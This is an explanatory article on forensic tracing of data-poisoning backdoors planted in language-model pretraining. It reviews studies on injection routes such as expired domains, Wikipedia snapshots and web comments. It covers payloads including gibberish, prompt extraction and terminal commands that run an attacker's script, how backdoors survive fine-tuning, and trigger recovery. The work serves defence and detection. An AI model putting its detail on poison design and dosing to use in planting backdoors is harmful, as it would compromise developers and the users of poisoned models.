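# Tracing poisoned pretraining documents after a model has been fine-tuned

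## The investigation and the terms it needs

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker plants text where the developer will collect it, and the finished model then behaves as the attacker wanted. Large language models learn mostly from text copied from the public web, where anyone can publish. In tracing, an investigator starts from bad behaviour in a finished model and tries to find the documents that caused it.

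Suppose a company runs a chat assistant. Users begin to report that the assistant answers in gibberish whenever a prompt contains a certain odd string, for instance in a pasted log file. Without the string, it works normally. The company trained the model on a billion web documents and then fine-tuned it on conversations that its own staff wrote and checked. Some of the web documents probably tie the string to gibberish, and the company wants to find them.

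Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this kind of attack with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on corpora that contained 100, 250 or 500 poison documents. Each poison document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the word SUDO in angle brackets and then several hundred random tokens. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poison documents, but did not work reliably at any size with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The team tested the models right after this first stage of training, before any further training. If the company in the example also faces 250 poison documents, one in every four million of its pages is poisoned.

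### How a model is made

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). During training, a program measures how badly the model predicted a batch of text, which is called the loss. It then computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. Finally, it adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss. A document's direct effect on the model is its share of that adjustment, whose size and direction depend on the parameters' values at that moment. The developer periodically saves a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint.

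Training happens in stages. In the notation of *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), stage *i* has its own data D_i and its own objective J_i, and its parameters θ_i start from wherever the previous stage left them. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a web-scale corpus. Many developers now add midtraining, which usually keeps the same objective but uses a smaller and more selective mix of text. Post-training follows, and has three common forms:

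- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers.
- Preference training, for instance by direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one.
- Reinforcement learning (RL), in which it produces its own answers, a checker scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely.

Pretraining uses far more data than the later stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining and another 50 or 100 billion to lengthen the texts the model can handle, before SFT, DPO and RL. The order of stages also varies. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents a flagship model with 375 billion parameters for which the developers ran RL first, separately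 in five subject areas. They then merged the five resulting models into one and finished with SFT, so an investigator would find five branches between the corpus and the final parameters.

### Poison, triggers and payloads

A poison document is a training document that someone planted to give the model a behaviour of their choosing. Usually the model shows this behaviour, called the payload, only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A backdoor is the learned link between the trigger and the payload, and it leaves the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged.

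The payload can be more harmful than gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poison. They then trained the models with clean SFT, DPO and RL to make agents that type commands into a terminal. The payload, a command that fetches a script from the attacker's server and runs it, survived the clean training. One trigger was a run of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker has to get in front of the agent. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which may already be on a victim's machine. The two triggers pose different problems for tracing because hardly any innocent page contains the run of punctuation marks, while many harmless pages could contain a path with the company's name in it.

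Poison documents don't have to look like attacks. Hu and colleagues used some mock transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger, but they also used plain prose, such as a note on a routine software change that mentions in passing which command goes with which path.

Some planted behaviour isn't tied to a secret trigger string. *f-INE* (2025) added slanted examples about Joe Biden and about abortion to a fine-tuning set, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 on it, and measured each example's effect on the model's sentiment towards the subject. Because this kind of bias has no trigger, an investigator can't compare answers to the same prompt with and without one, and must first decide what an unslanted answer would have looked like.

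### Four questions

An investigation involves four questions, each with its own family of methods.

| Question | Methods |
|---|---|
| Is the model poisoned? | Backdoor detection, from the model's behaviour or its internal activity |
| What is the trigger? | Trigger recovery: a search for inputs that switch the payload on |
| Was this document in the training data? | A look in the corpus or, failing that, membership inference |
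| Did this document cause the behaviour? | Training data attribution, then a removal test |

Ordinary benchmarks are of little use for detecting poisoning. At 4 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in the training data using only the model's behaviour, such as the probability it assigns to the text. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to some behaviour. The best-known attribution methods are influence functions. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that these aim to measure the leave-one-out effect, which is how the model's behaviour changes if one example is deleted and the model is retrained. Retraining for every document would take too much compute,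 so an influence function estimates the change from gradients and the curvature of the loss, which describes how the gradients shift as the parameters move. A removal test actually removes examples, usually a whole group of suspects at once, by retraining without them or by approximately untraining the model on them.

Investigators can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. In Anthropic's runs with 100 poison documents, a text search of the corpus would have found all of them, yet the models had no reliable backdoor. Finding a poison document therefore doesn't show that it had an effect. A document can also affect a model's behavior without containing any visible sign of that behavior. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers addressed to a user called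 Michael. A copy of the same model had written the lists after being instructed to speak only German, though they contain no German words. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the training set also included 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael. The experiment used fine-tuning data, which are very different from a web corpus, and had no later training stage. But the difficulty is general, because whether a document is responsible for a behavior depends on what else was in the training set.

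A membership test can come out positive for a document the model never saw if the corpus held a near copy of it. According to *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), a positive score therefore can't prove that the model saw an exact record. An attribution score can be high because a document shares some incidental feature with the prompt. Sindlinger and colleagues pretrained small models, on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that carried a particular fact or grammatical pattern. The models had no later training stage, but the examples that influence functions ranked highest still did not always contain the fact or pattern, though they were relevant on average.

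### Three levels of access

What an investigator can establish depends on what they can access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) propose organising investigations of AI incidents primarily by level of access rather than type of system. They also class attribution and membership results as indicators, not proof of cause, even when the investigator has full access.

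The developer comes closest to that position, with the corpus, the order in which the model saw the documents, and the checkpoints. A developer can search the corpus for the trigger to narrow it to a set of candidate documents. Influence functions can then rank the candidates, and a removal test can check those ranked highest. If the behaviour first appears between two checkpoints, the developer can use the data order to identify the documents the model saw in that interval. However, *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports that large training pipelines typically do not retain gradients, so the investigator has to recompute them or do without.

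An outsider studying a fully open model has nearly the same materials. Ettinger and colleagues released the data mixes for every stage of Olmo 3, along with the intermediate checkpoints. The *K2-Horizon* release contains 380 checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of training data for its six models, although outsiders have to regenerate the mid- and post-training data with the published code. Ai2 (2025) also offers OlmoTrace, a tool that shows which training documents contain text matching a model's answer. Such an outsider mostly lacks money. Training the main 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost roughly $2.75 million to rent. Most people can't afford a full retraining, but partial reruns are feasible. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the data order of the 1-billion-parameter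 version of OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, then repeated its 50-billion-token midtraining with 7,814 of their own documents swapped in.

Most outsiders have only the weights (the final parameters) or an API, a paid connection through which they send prompts and receive answers. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases. Of the 27 classed as open weights only, none gave enough information to reproduce the training data or gave access to the training code. All 14 open-source releases did, though this contrast is partly a result of how the releases were classified. Someone with the weights can look for triggers, inspect the model's internal activity, and compute probabilities and gradients for any text they supply. But they have no list of suspect documents, so they must guess at candidates, perhaps from a public web crawl, and rely on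 membership inference. Someone with only an API can often study only the model's behaviour, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the provider may replace the model between the incident and the investigation. An outsider with either kind of access may well be able to show that a model has a backdoor and even find the trigger, but identifying the poisoned documents is harder.

### Scoring a tracing method

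To see how well a method finds poison, researchers need to know the right answer in advance, and real corpora come without one, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out. So they plant the poison themselves and count. Imagine 10,000 documents, 100 of them poison, and a method that flags 179:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poison | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
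| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of all poison documents that the method flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent documents that it wrongly flags, 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poison, 80 of 179, or about 45%. Precision falls as poison becomes rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, and poison is very rare in a corpus of a billion documents. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022), an early traceback study, reported precision above 98.4% and recall of 96.8%, but for image and malware classifiers, whose training sets are very different from web data.

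Most methods give each document a score, and the investigator chooses the cut-off. AUC, the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, summarizes the ranking across all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a random poison document scores above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two poison documents score 0.9 and 0.4 and three innocent ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the poison document scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUC is 0.83.

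A score can have a respectable AUC and still produce a ranking whose top entries are useless. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues tried to distinguish documents the model had seen once in midtraining from matched documents it had not seen. Using a nearly identical model trained without the documents for comparison, they got an AUC of 0.767 before any post-training. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the same score caught 3.8% of the seen documents.

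### Why later training makes tracing harder

Gao and colleagues traced bad code completions to poison in the fine-tuning data. They assumed that the pretrained model was clean, so the suspect data and the bad behaviour came from the same stage. The company with the gibberish problem suspects its pretraining documents, but the behaviour it observes comes from the final parameters, which every training stage has altered.

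This is a particular problem for gradient-based methods. The standard influence formula assumes that the model's parameters minimize the loss on the data in question. Even pretrained models rarely meet this condition, and post-training then changes the parameters to suit other data and other objectives. An exact calculation would have to trace the small change that one web page made to the pretrained parameters through every later update.

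The behaviour may also appear in a later training stage than the one that introduced it. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor barely showed after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the chat format of the test prompts, but it appeared after SFT on clean data. An investigator who tested successive checkpoints with those prompts could easily have blamed the SFT data.

Traces also fade with further training. Banaei and colleagues measured how much more probable their inserted documents became to the model. For documents inserted during roughly the first sixth of midtraining, at most 21% of the peak effect remained at the end of that stage. The full post-training recipe of SFT, DPO and RL then left 89% of the average effect in place, so most of the fading in this run came from further midtraining. The result comes from one small model and measures familiarity with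 a text, which may not fade at the same rate as a backdoor.

Fine-tuning also makes removal tests longer. After deleting the suspect documents and repeating pretraining, the developer must repeat every later training stage to get a model comparable to the original fine-tuned one. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this would take about 47 days for pretraining and midtraining and another nine for post-training.

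## How poison planted in pretraining outlasts fine-tuning

To poison a model in pretraining, an attacker first has to get text into its corpus. Research on poisoning used to assume that the attacker had already done this. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows two ways an outsider could do it.

One way to poison pretraining data exploits datasets that consist of web addresses instead of stored files. Several large sets of captioned images took this form, so everyone who used one had to download the images afresh. Some of the addresses belonged to domains whose registration had lapsed, and whoever bought such a domain could serve any image from it. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two sets, which held about 400 million and 700 million images. They also searched two image sets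 for signs that someone had already used the expired domains, and found none. The other way exploits the timing of the Wikipedia snapshots that developers train on. Wikipedia publishes these twice a month, and the team could predict when the copying process would reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot, even if a moderator reverts it minutes later.

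Both routes make the live web an unreliable record of what a model was trained on. The poisoned version of an article may exist only in one old snapshot, and a URL in the corpus may now lead to a different page. An investigator needs the stored training text, or at least an archived copy from when the data was collected.

Attackers can also plant poison in the comments under other people's web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training corpus. The study sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that most open corpora draw on, and multiplied three probabilities. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. They survived conversion to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and the page then passed the filters published for Olmo 3's corpus in 5.5% of cases.

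0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

By this estimate, an attacker who wanted 250 poison documents in the corpus would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. The true number is probably higher, because Graf and colleagues put their comments into stored copies of pages, where no spam filter or moderator could stop them. Also, in their survey of comment platforms, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted them without an account. They also examined automated advertisements and found no advertiser's text in the extracted pages, so an investigator can give that route low priority.

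The test comments averaged 37.5 words, so a page poisoned through its comments is almost entirely harmless text, and a method that evaluates whole documents may detect little wrong with it. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages, strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of them, but claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore have removed most of the poison behind the company's gibberish problem. A planted opinion would often have survived, but in words the attacker didn't write, so the investigator would need a record linking each rewritten text to its source page.

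### Which planted behaviours persisted

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison pretraining itself and then test the finished chatbots. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, and followed this with clean SFT and DPO. They thought 0.1% realistic because, by their estimate, an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of a similar corpus through Wikipedia alone. The poison took the form of mock conversations, and each model received one of four kinds:

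- Denial of service, in which a trigger makes the model answer in gibberish.
- Context extraction, in which a trigger makes it repeat its prompt, including any private instructions.
- Jailbreaking, in which a trigger makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Belief manipulation, which has no trigger and makes the model favour one product over a rival, or a false statement over a true one, whoever is asking.

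Every kind of attack except jailbreaking still had a measurable effect after DPO, though the strength varied. With denial of service, the models answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish. Context extraction worked better in larger models. Above 1 billion parameters, the trigger extracted more of the prompt from a poisoned model than a hand-written attack did from a clean one. Belief manipulation shifted the models towards the attacker's answers, including on questions that were not in the poisoned data.

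After post-training, the observed payload may look quite different from the one in the poisoned documents. Zhang and colleagues found that their jailbreak trigger caused no consistent rise in unsafe answers, but it still changed what the models wrote, often into incoherent text. An investigator who saw only that text might search the corpus for gibberish, although the responsible documents were readable conversations about harmful requests.

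Zhang and colleagues then tried smaller doses of the denial-of-service poison. It worked about as well at 0.01% of tokens as at 0.1%, and still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or one million tokens in this corpus.

### The number of documents and continued clean training

These doses are shares of a corpus, and a fixed share of a larger corpus means more documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment by Anthropic and its partners in which 250 documents were enough at every model size. Whether the poisoning worked depended on how many poisoned documents the model had trained on, and the amount of clean text made little difference. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the team also halved and doubled the corpus for two of the smaller sizes.

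The poison is harder to find in a larger corpus, because a search through ten times as much text may return ten times as many false alarms for the same few hundred poison documents.

In separate experiments, Souly and colleagues tested how continued training affects a backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed pretraining from a public checkpoint and added a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test prompts on which the payload appears, fell slowly. In another run, they inserted five fully poisoned batches, about 5,000 sequences, near the end of pretraining. The ASR then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of the clean steps lowered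 it by a similar amount.

How the poison was spread over the training steps also affected how fast the backdoor faded. Three schedules all produced an ASR near 100% at first, but it then fell at different rates, and one schedule's ASR dropped faster than another's early on but later ended up higher. Souly and colleagues declined to state a rule from only three schedules. Even so, the result shows that an investigator can't infer the number of poisoned documents from the strength of a backdoor.

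Fine-tuning against the payload worked much faster. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, which brought the attack success rate close to zero, with or without ordinary instruction training beforehand. But these examples directly contradicted the payload, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no particular reason to include them. The team says it did not test realistic post-training.

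### A backdoor followed through every stage

Hu and colleagues tested a fuller sequence, using clean SFT, DPO and RL to turn their poisoned models into terminal agents. They wrote about 1,000 test prompts for each trigger, sampled 32 answers to each prompt, and counted a prompt as a success if at least one answer contained the attacker's command. They chose this lenient rule because a deployed agent may meet a trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success.

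The table gives the ASR under this rule when poison that states the trigger and payload in ordinary prose makes up 0.1% of the corpus. Each percentage is the mean of three training runs with different random seeds.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Lowest and highest run after RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary string (a file path) | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
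| Ordinary string (a file path) | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| Ordinary string (a file path) | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
| Rare string (punctuation marks) | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
| Rare string (punctuation marks) | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
| Rare string (punctuation marks) | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

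DPO changed almost nothing, and RL lowered some of the figures modestly. The unpoisoned models never produced the command, so the poison must have caused it.

A success rate over 32 samples can be much higher than the rate for a single answer. If the payload appears in a share *p* of the answers to every prompt, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)³², or about 27% when *p* = 1%. After RL, the payload appeared in 50.9% of the 4-billion-parameter model's single answers with the ordinary trigger and in 1.8% with the rare trigger. If that 1.8% had been spread evenly over the prompts, the success rate over 32 samples would have been around 40%, but it was 10.5%. The payload was evidently concentrated on a minority of prompts, so an investigator who tried the right trigger on a handful of other prompts could easily conclude that it did nothing.

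Results also vary widely between seeds. Three 1.7-billion-parameter models, trained with the same recipe and amount of poison, ended between 24.4% and 83.5%. The largest model's high average before SFT comes mostly from one run, at 85.0%. The other two runs stayed below 5% and would have looked almost clean at that point.

The later stages of the experiment were small, with 9,369 preference pairs for DPO and 200 terminal tasks for RL. Hu and colleagues did no midtraining and name its effect as an open question. This could matter because most of the fading in the OLMo 2 experiment came from midtraining.

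### What the documents look like

Hu and colleagues compared their two designs of poison, which they call demonstrations and declarations. Demonstrations are the mock transcripts, and declarations are plain prose that states the link between trigger and payload as a fact. After RL, the 4-billion-parameter models reached 92.7% with declarations and 3.2% with demonstrations when the trigger was a file path. With the rare string as the trigger, they reached 10.5% with declarations and 0.0% with demonstrations.

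Transcripts are fairly easy to look for because they contain the markers that chat formats use to separate speakers. Declarations have no such markers, and Hu and colleagues varied their subject and style so widely that the documents share little except the association itself. An investigator who searches only for conversations showing the bad behaviour would miss all the declarations. The declarations also came in more styles than the demonstrations, so the difference between stating a behaviour and showing it may not explain the whole gap.

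The choice of trigger also affects the search. The ordinary trigger occurs in harmless pages, and it also worked on paths that no poison document contained. After SFT, the largest models reached 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on paths from the poison. A search for the exact path in a victim's incident report may therefore find no documents, so the investigator has to work out which part of the path matters.

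The two triggers were tested with different kinds of requests, so the results don't establish that ordinary triggers are nine times as effective as rare ones. With the ordinary trigger, users asked the agent to set up software, which can plausibly involve downloading and running a script. The rare trigger was tested on unrelated file and system operations, and requests to download or install anything were deliberately excluded. The reported controls also don't include the setup requests with another company's name in the path. Part of the 92.7% may reflect how well the payload suited the request, in which case a trigger that looks weak in one test could be strong in another.

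### How many documents to look for

The full dose was 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly half a million declarations. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses with the rare string in the 4-billion-parameter model, but did only one run at each dose. After RL, the ASR was 20.0% at the full dose, 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The last figure is 14 prompts out of 1,000, with 32 attempts at each, and the payload appeared in 0.07% of individual answers. It never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger. The backdoor at this dose was therefore probably real, but the evidence for it is one model and a few dozen answers at most.

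In five further runs with 250 documents, across the three model sizes, the ASR was zero after every post-training stage. Souly and colleagues planted a much simpler behaviour and measured it before any fine-tuning, so these results don't contradict theirs. But 250 is not a universal estimate of how many poisoned documents an investigator should expect. A few hundred could explain a trigger for gibberish, while the available results suggest that a trigger for a specific terminal command that survives post-training requires at least thousands, and far more if the backdoor works reliably.

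A larger attack leaves more evidence, which should help an investigator find a first example. But even a search that recovered 99% of half a million declarations would leave 5,000, twice as many as in the run that still showed a faint backdoor. The results are too inconsistent to show how many could safely remain. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a smaller corpus with 50,000 documents reached 20.8%, far above the larger model's 0.8% for the same number.

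### Bias and false beliefs

Zhang and colleagues measured planted opinions by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to an answer favouring the attacker's choice and one favouring the alternative. Graf and colleagues used a similar test on their own models, which had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Their poison favoured one company in each of three competing pairs, and the only training after pretraining was clean SFT.

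Poisoning 0.1% of pretraining tokens raised the preference for the attacker's company by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. After SFT, the increase was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. In the largest model, poisoned text that labeled the question and the answer still had a small effect after SFT, while the same kind of text without labels had none.

This runs against the trend in Hu and colleagues' results, where larger models kept more of the backdoor. The experiments differ too much to say why. Graf and colleagues measured a general preference, while Hu and colleagues measured a specific command in response to a trigger. Graf and colleagues' poison for each company pair also consisted of only 40 short texts, repeated until they made up the chosen share of the corpus. In the largest run at 0.1%, each text appeared more than 10,000 times. Hu and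 colleagues used widely varied documents, which may teach an association in a way that carries over better to new settings. Zhang and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and saw a clear effect of size only for context extraction.

An investigator can infer little about the amount of poison from the bias that survives fine-tuning. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, raising the dose a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, increased the effect after SFT only from 2.3 to 2.6 points. The test used 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies, so such small differences are also hard to establish. An investigator would want many more questions and, if possible, an unpoisoned model of the same kind for comparison, because even the clean models in this experiment leaned slightly towards the attacker's side.

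The poisoned documents would be hard to recognise. A planted comment that praises one car maker over another looks like thousands of sincere ones, and its claim may even be defensible. Repeated wording across unrelated sites could reveal a campaign, but an attacker can vary the wording, and if the developer also rewrites the text, the copies would be even harder to spot.

### Why some poison persists

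Hu and colleagues suggest that poison written as demonstrations teaches the model a way of responding, which clean conversations in post-training can overwrite, while poison written as declarations teaches it something more like a belief about what a situation requires. Post-training can show the model how to use a terminal without correcting that belief.

The gap between the designs fits this account, but doesn't test it directly. With demonstrations, the payload hardly appeared at any stage in the chat format used for testing. Later training may have overwritten a response that the model had learned, or the model may never have learned it in a form that transferred to a new chat format. Telling these apart would require testing the models in the poison's own formats before and after SFT. Zhang and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with the account, because the gibberish persisted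 almost perfectly even though all their poison consisted of demonstrations in chat formats that the finished models did not use.

A broader explanation is that later training removes mainly what its examples contradict. Safety training discourages compliance with harmful requests, and the jailbreak disappeared. English answers to German questions contradict a switch into German, and that backdoor nearly disappeared too. Ordinary terminal tasks contain no examples of what to do when the trigger appears, so nothing in them directly contradicts the planted command.

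Gradients make this idea more exact. Let *g*_c be the gradient of the loss on clean fine-tuning data and *g*_b the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger works well. A small training step of size η on the clean data changes the backdoor loss by approximately −η *g*_b · *g*_c. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and clean training preserves or strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, clean training weakens the backdoor, and if they are at right angles, the step has almost no effect.

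*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) develops this argument for triggers that an attacker has optimised to align the gradients. The poison in that work was not planted in pretraining, and an attacker who can only post on the web has much less control over the gradients. None of the pretraining experiments measured whether the gradients were aligned. The simple version of the explanation also does not easily account for Graf and colleagues' results. Their SFT data covered general chat and safety, which would not obviously contradict a preference for one car maker, so unrelated training can evidently erode a planted behaviour too.

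The same post-training method can also have different effects on different backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model whose SFT data was 2% poison had an attack success rate above 90%, but one stage of clean DPO deactivated the backdoor. Hu and colleagues' models of the same size kept their backdoors through DPO. The difference could come from the stage at which the model learned the backdoor, or from the preference pairs. Hu and colleagues' pairs concerned safety and had little to do with terminal commands.

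Later training can also strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted one in the SFT data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Clean RL then raised the rate of the planted behaviour on the training prompts from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98%, because the behaviour earned higher rewards. In a case like this, an investigator who looks for the data that made the behaviour common will find the clean RL data and miss the poisoned SFT data that introduced it.

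## Finding the trigger and the training stage

Before using an attribution method, the investigator has to specify which behaviour to explain. Most of these methods define a training example's effect relative to a specific target, such as the model's prediction on one test input (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*). In tracing, the target is a query, which consists of a prompt and the output whose cause the investigator wants to find.

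The query has to isolate the suspect behaviour. If the company with the gibberish problem used a whole user conversation as its query, the top-ranked documents might simply be about log files. Comparing two versions of one prompt avoids much of this. Hu and colleagues tested their rare trigger inside a pasted snippet, such as a chat message, and also ran a control version with a neutral identifier in the trigger's place. Without the trigger, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of answers, so the surrounding text was not what switched it on. A pair like this gives the investigator one quantity to trace:

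φ = log *P*(payload | prompt with the trigger) − log *P*(payload | same prompt with a neutral string)

A document that makes shell commands more likely everywhere raises both terms, so its effect largely cancels out. Contrastive influence scores use the same idea.

To test for a bias, which has no trigger to remove, an investigator can ask the same question about two people or two companies and compare the answers. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to answer negatively whenever a prompt concerned Elon Musk. The training data paired prompts about Musk with similar prompts about other subjects, which had neutral answers. With the strongest backdoor at each of six model sizes, 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed Musk were negative about him, while prompts on other subjects produced this result at most 3% of the time. Real cases will be less clear, because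 people and companies differ and some difference in tone is fair. An investigator would want several comparable names and, if possible, an unpoisoned model's answers to the same questions. The query is then the part of the difference that these comparisons don't explain.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

Sometimes a user's report includes a prompt that contains the trigger. The investigator can then delete parts of the prompt one at a time to see which deletion stops the payload, sampling many answers each time in case the payload is intermittent. Without such a prompt, the investigator has to search for the trigger.

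Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use the model's own memory to narrow the search. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It works roughly as follows:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue. The scanner does this under 510 different sampling settings, and poisoned models often reproduce whole training examples, including the trigger.
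2. Group similar outputs and collect the character strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into short token sequences and put each one in front of ordinary prompts.
4. Rank the sequences by how far they change the model's behaviour. With a real trigger, the model pays little attention from the prompt back to the trigger, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the answer to the prompt alone.

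*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, and AI News reports no false positives on 13 clean ones. But Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned the backdoor in SFT. Prompting a model with the marker that opens a user's turn is a natural way to bring out chat data, but poison planted in pretraining may be plain prose that never followed such a marker. Later training may also have weakened the model's memory of it. An investigator could try prompts that look like the start of a web page, but whether poison from pretraining would leak this way is untested.

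A recovered string can activate the backdoor without matching the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a five-token trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token produced the payload about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter model often responded to three or more of the tokens, while a third model was less responsive to partial triggers. A partial trigger is enough to show that the model has a backdoor, but it may be a poor search term for finding the poisoned documents. For example, the 270-million-parameter model responded to a single vertical bar, which also appears in many unpoisoned documents.

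### Trying every token

Hughes and colleagues tested a more direct approach on ToxScreen, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They planted all the backdoors during fine-tuning and did no further training afterwards. Each training set had at most a few thousand examples, and for most models 10% of the examples were poisoned. The investigator has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as compliance with harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

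The method adds one candidate token at a time to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by attack success rate. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The team tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the true trigger, and placed each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A real investigator would not know whether the pool contained the trigger or where to place it.

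Hughes and colleagues also swept clean models, which they had fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, and no token stood out comparably. This is encouraging, but one clean control per model gives only a rough idea of how often the method would raise a false alarm.

High scores in a poisoned model can also be misleading. On Qwen3-4B, trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place rank there is uninformative. On another task with the same model, the true trigger ranked 345th. Many of the competing tokens were generic jailbreaks, inputs that bypass a model's safety training without any backdoor. Three methods that used gradients to optimise a prompt recovered no triggers and found only such jailbreaks.

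To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues used second derivatives to measure how tightly the model's refusal behaviour, parameters and input are coupled. Planted triggers reduced this coupling more than most jailbreaks did. A cut-off at 80% of the normal value removed most false candidates and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the cut-off is 70% in the paper's method but 80% in its results, so the filter still needs a test with a threshold fixed in advance.

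The sweep tests only single tokens. Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million answers. Testing all 576 million ordered pairs of those tokens would require about 86 billion, and many triggers are longer than two tokens. A single-token sweep would find a longer trigger only if one of its tokens worked alone.

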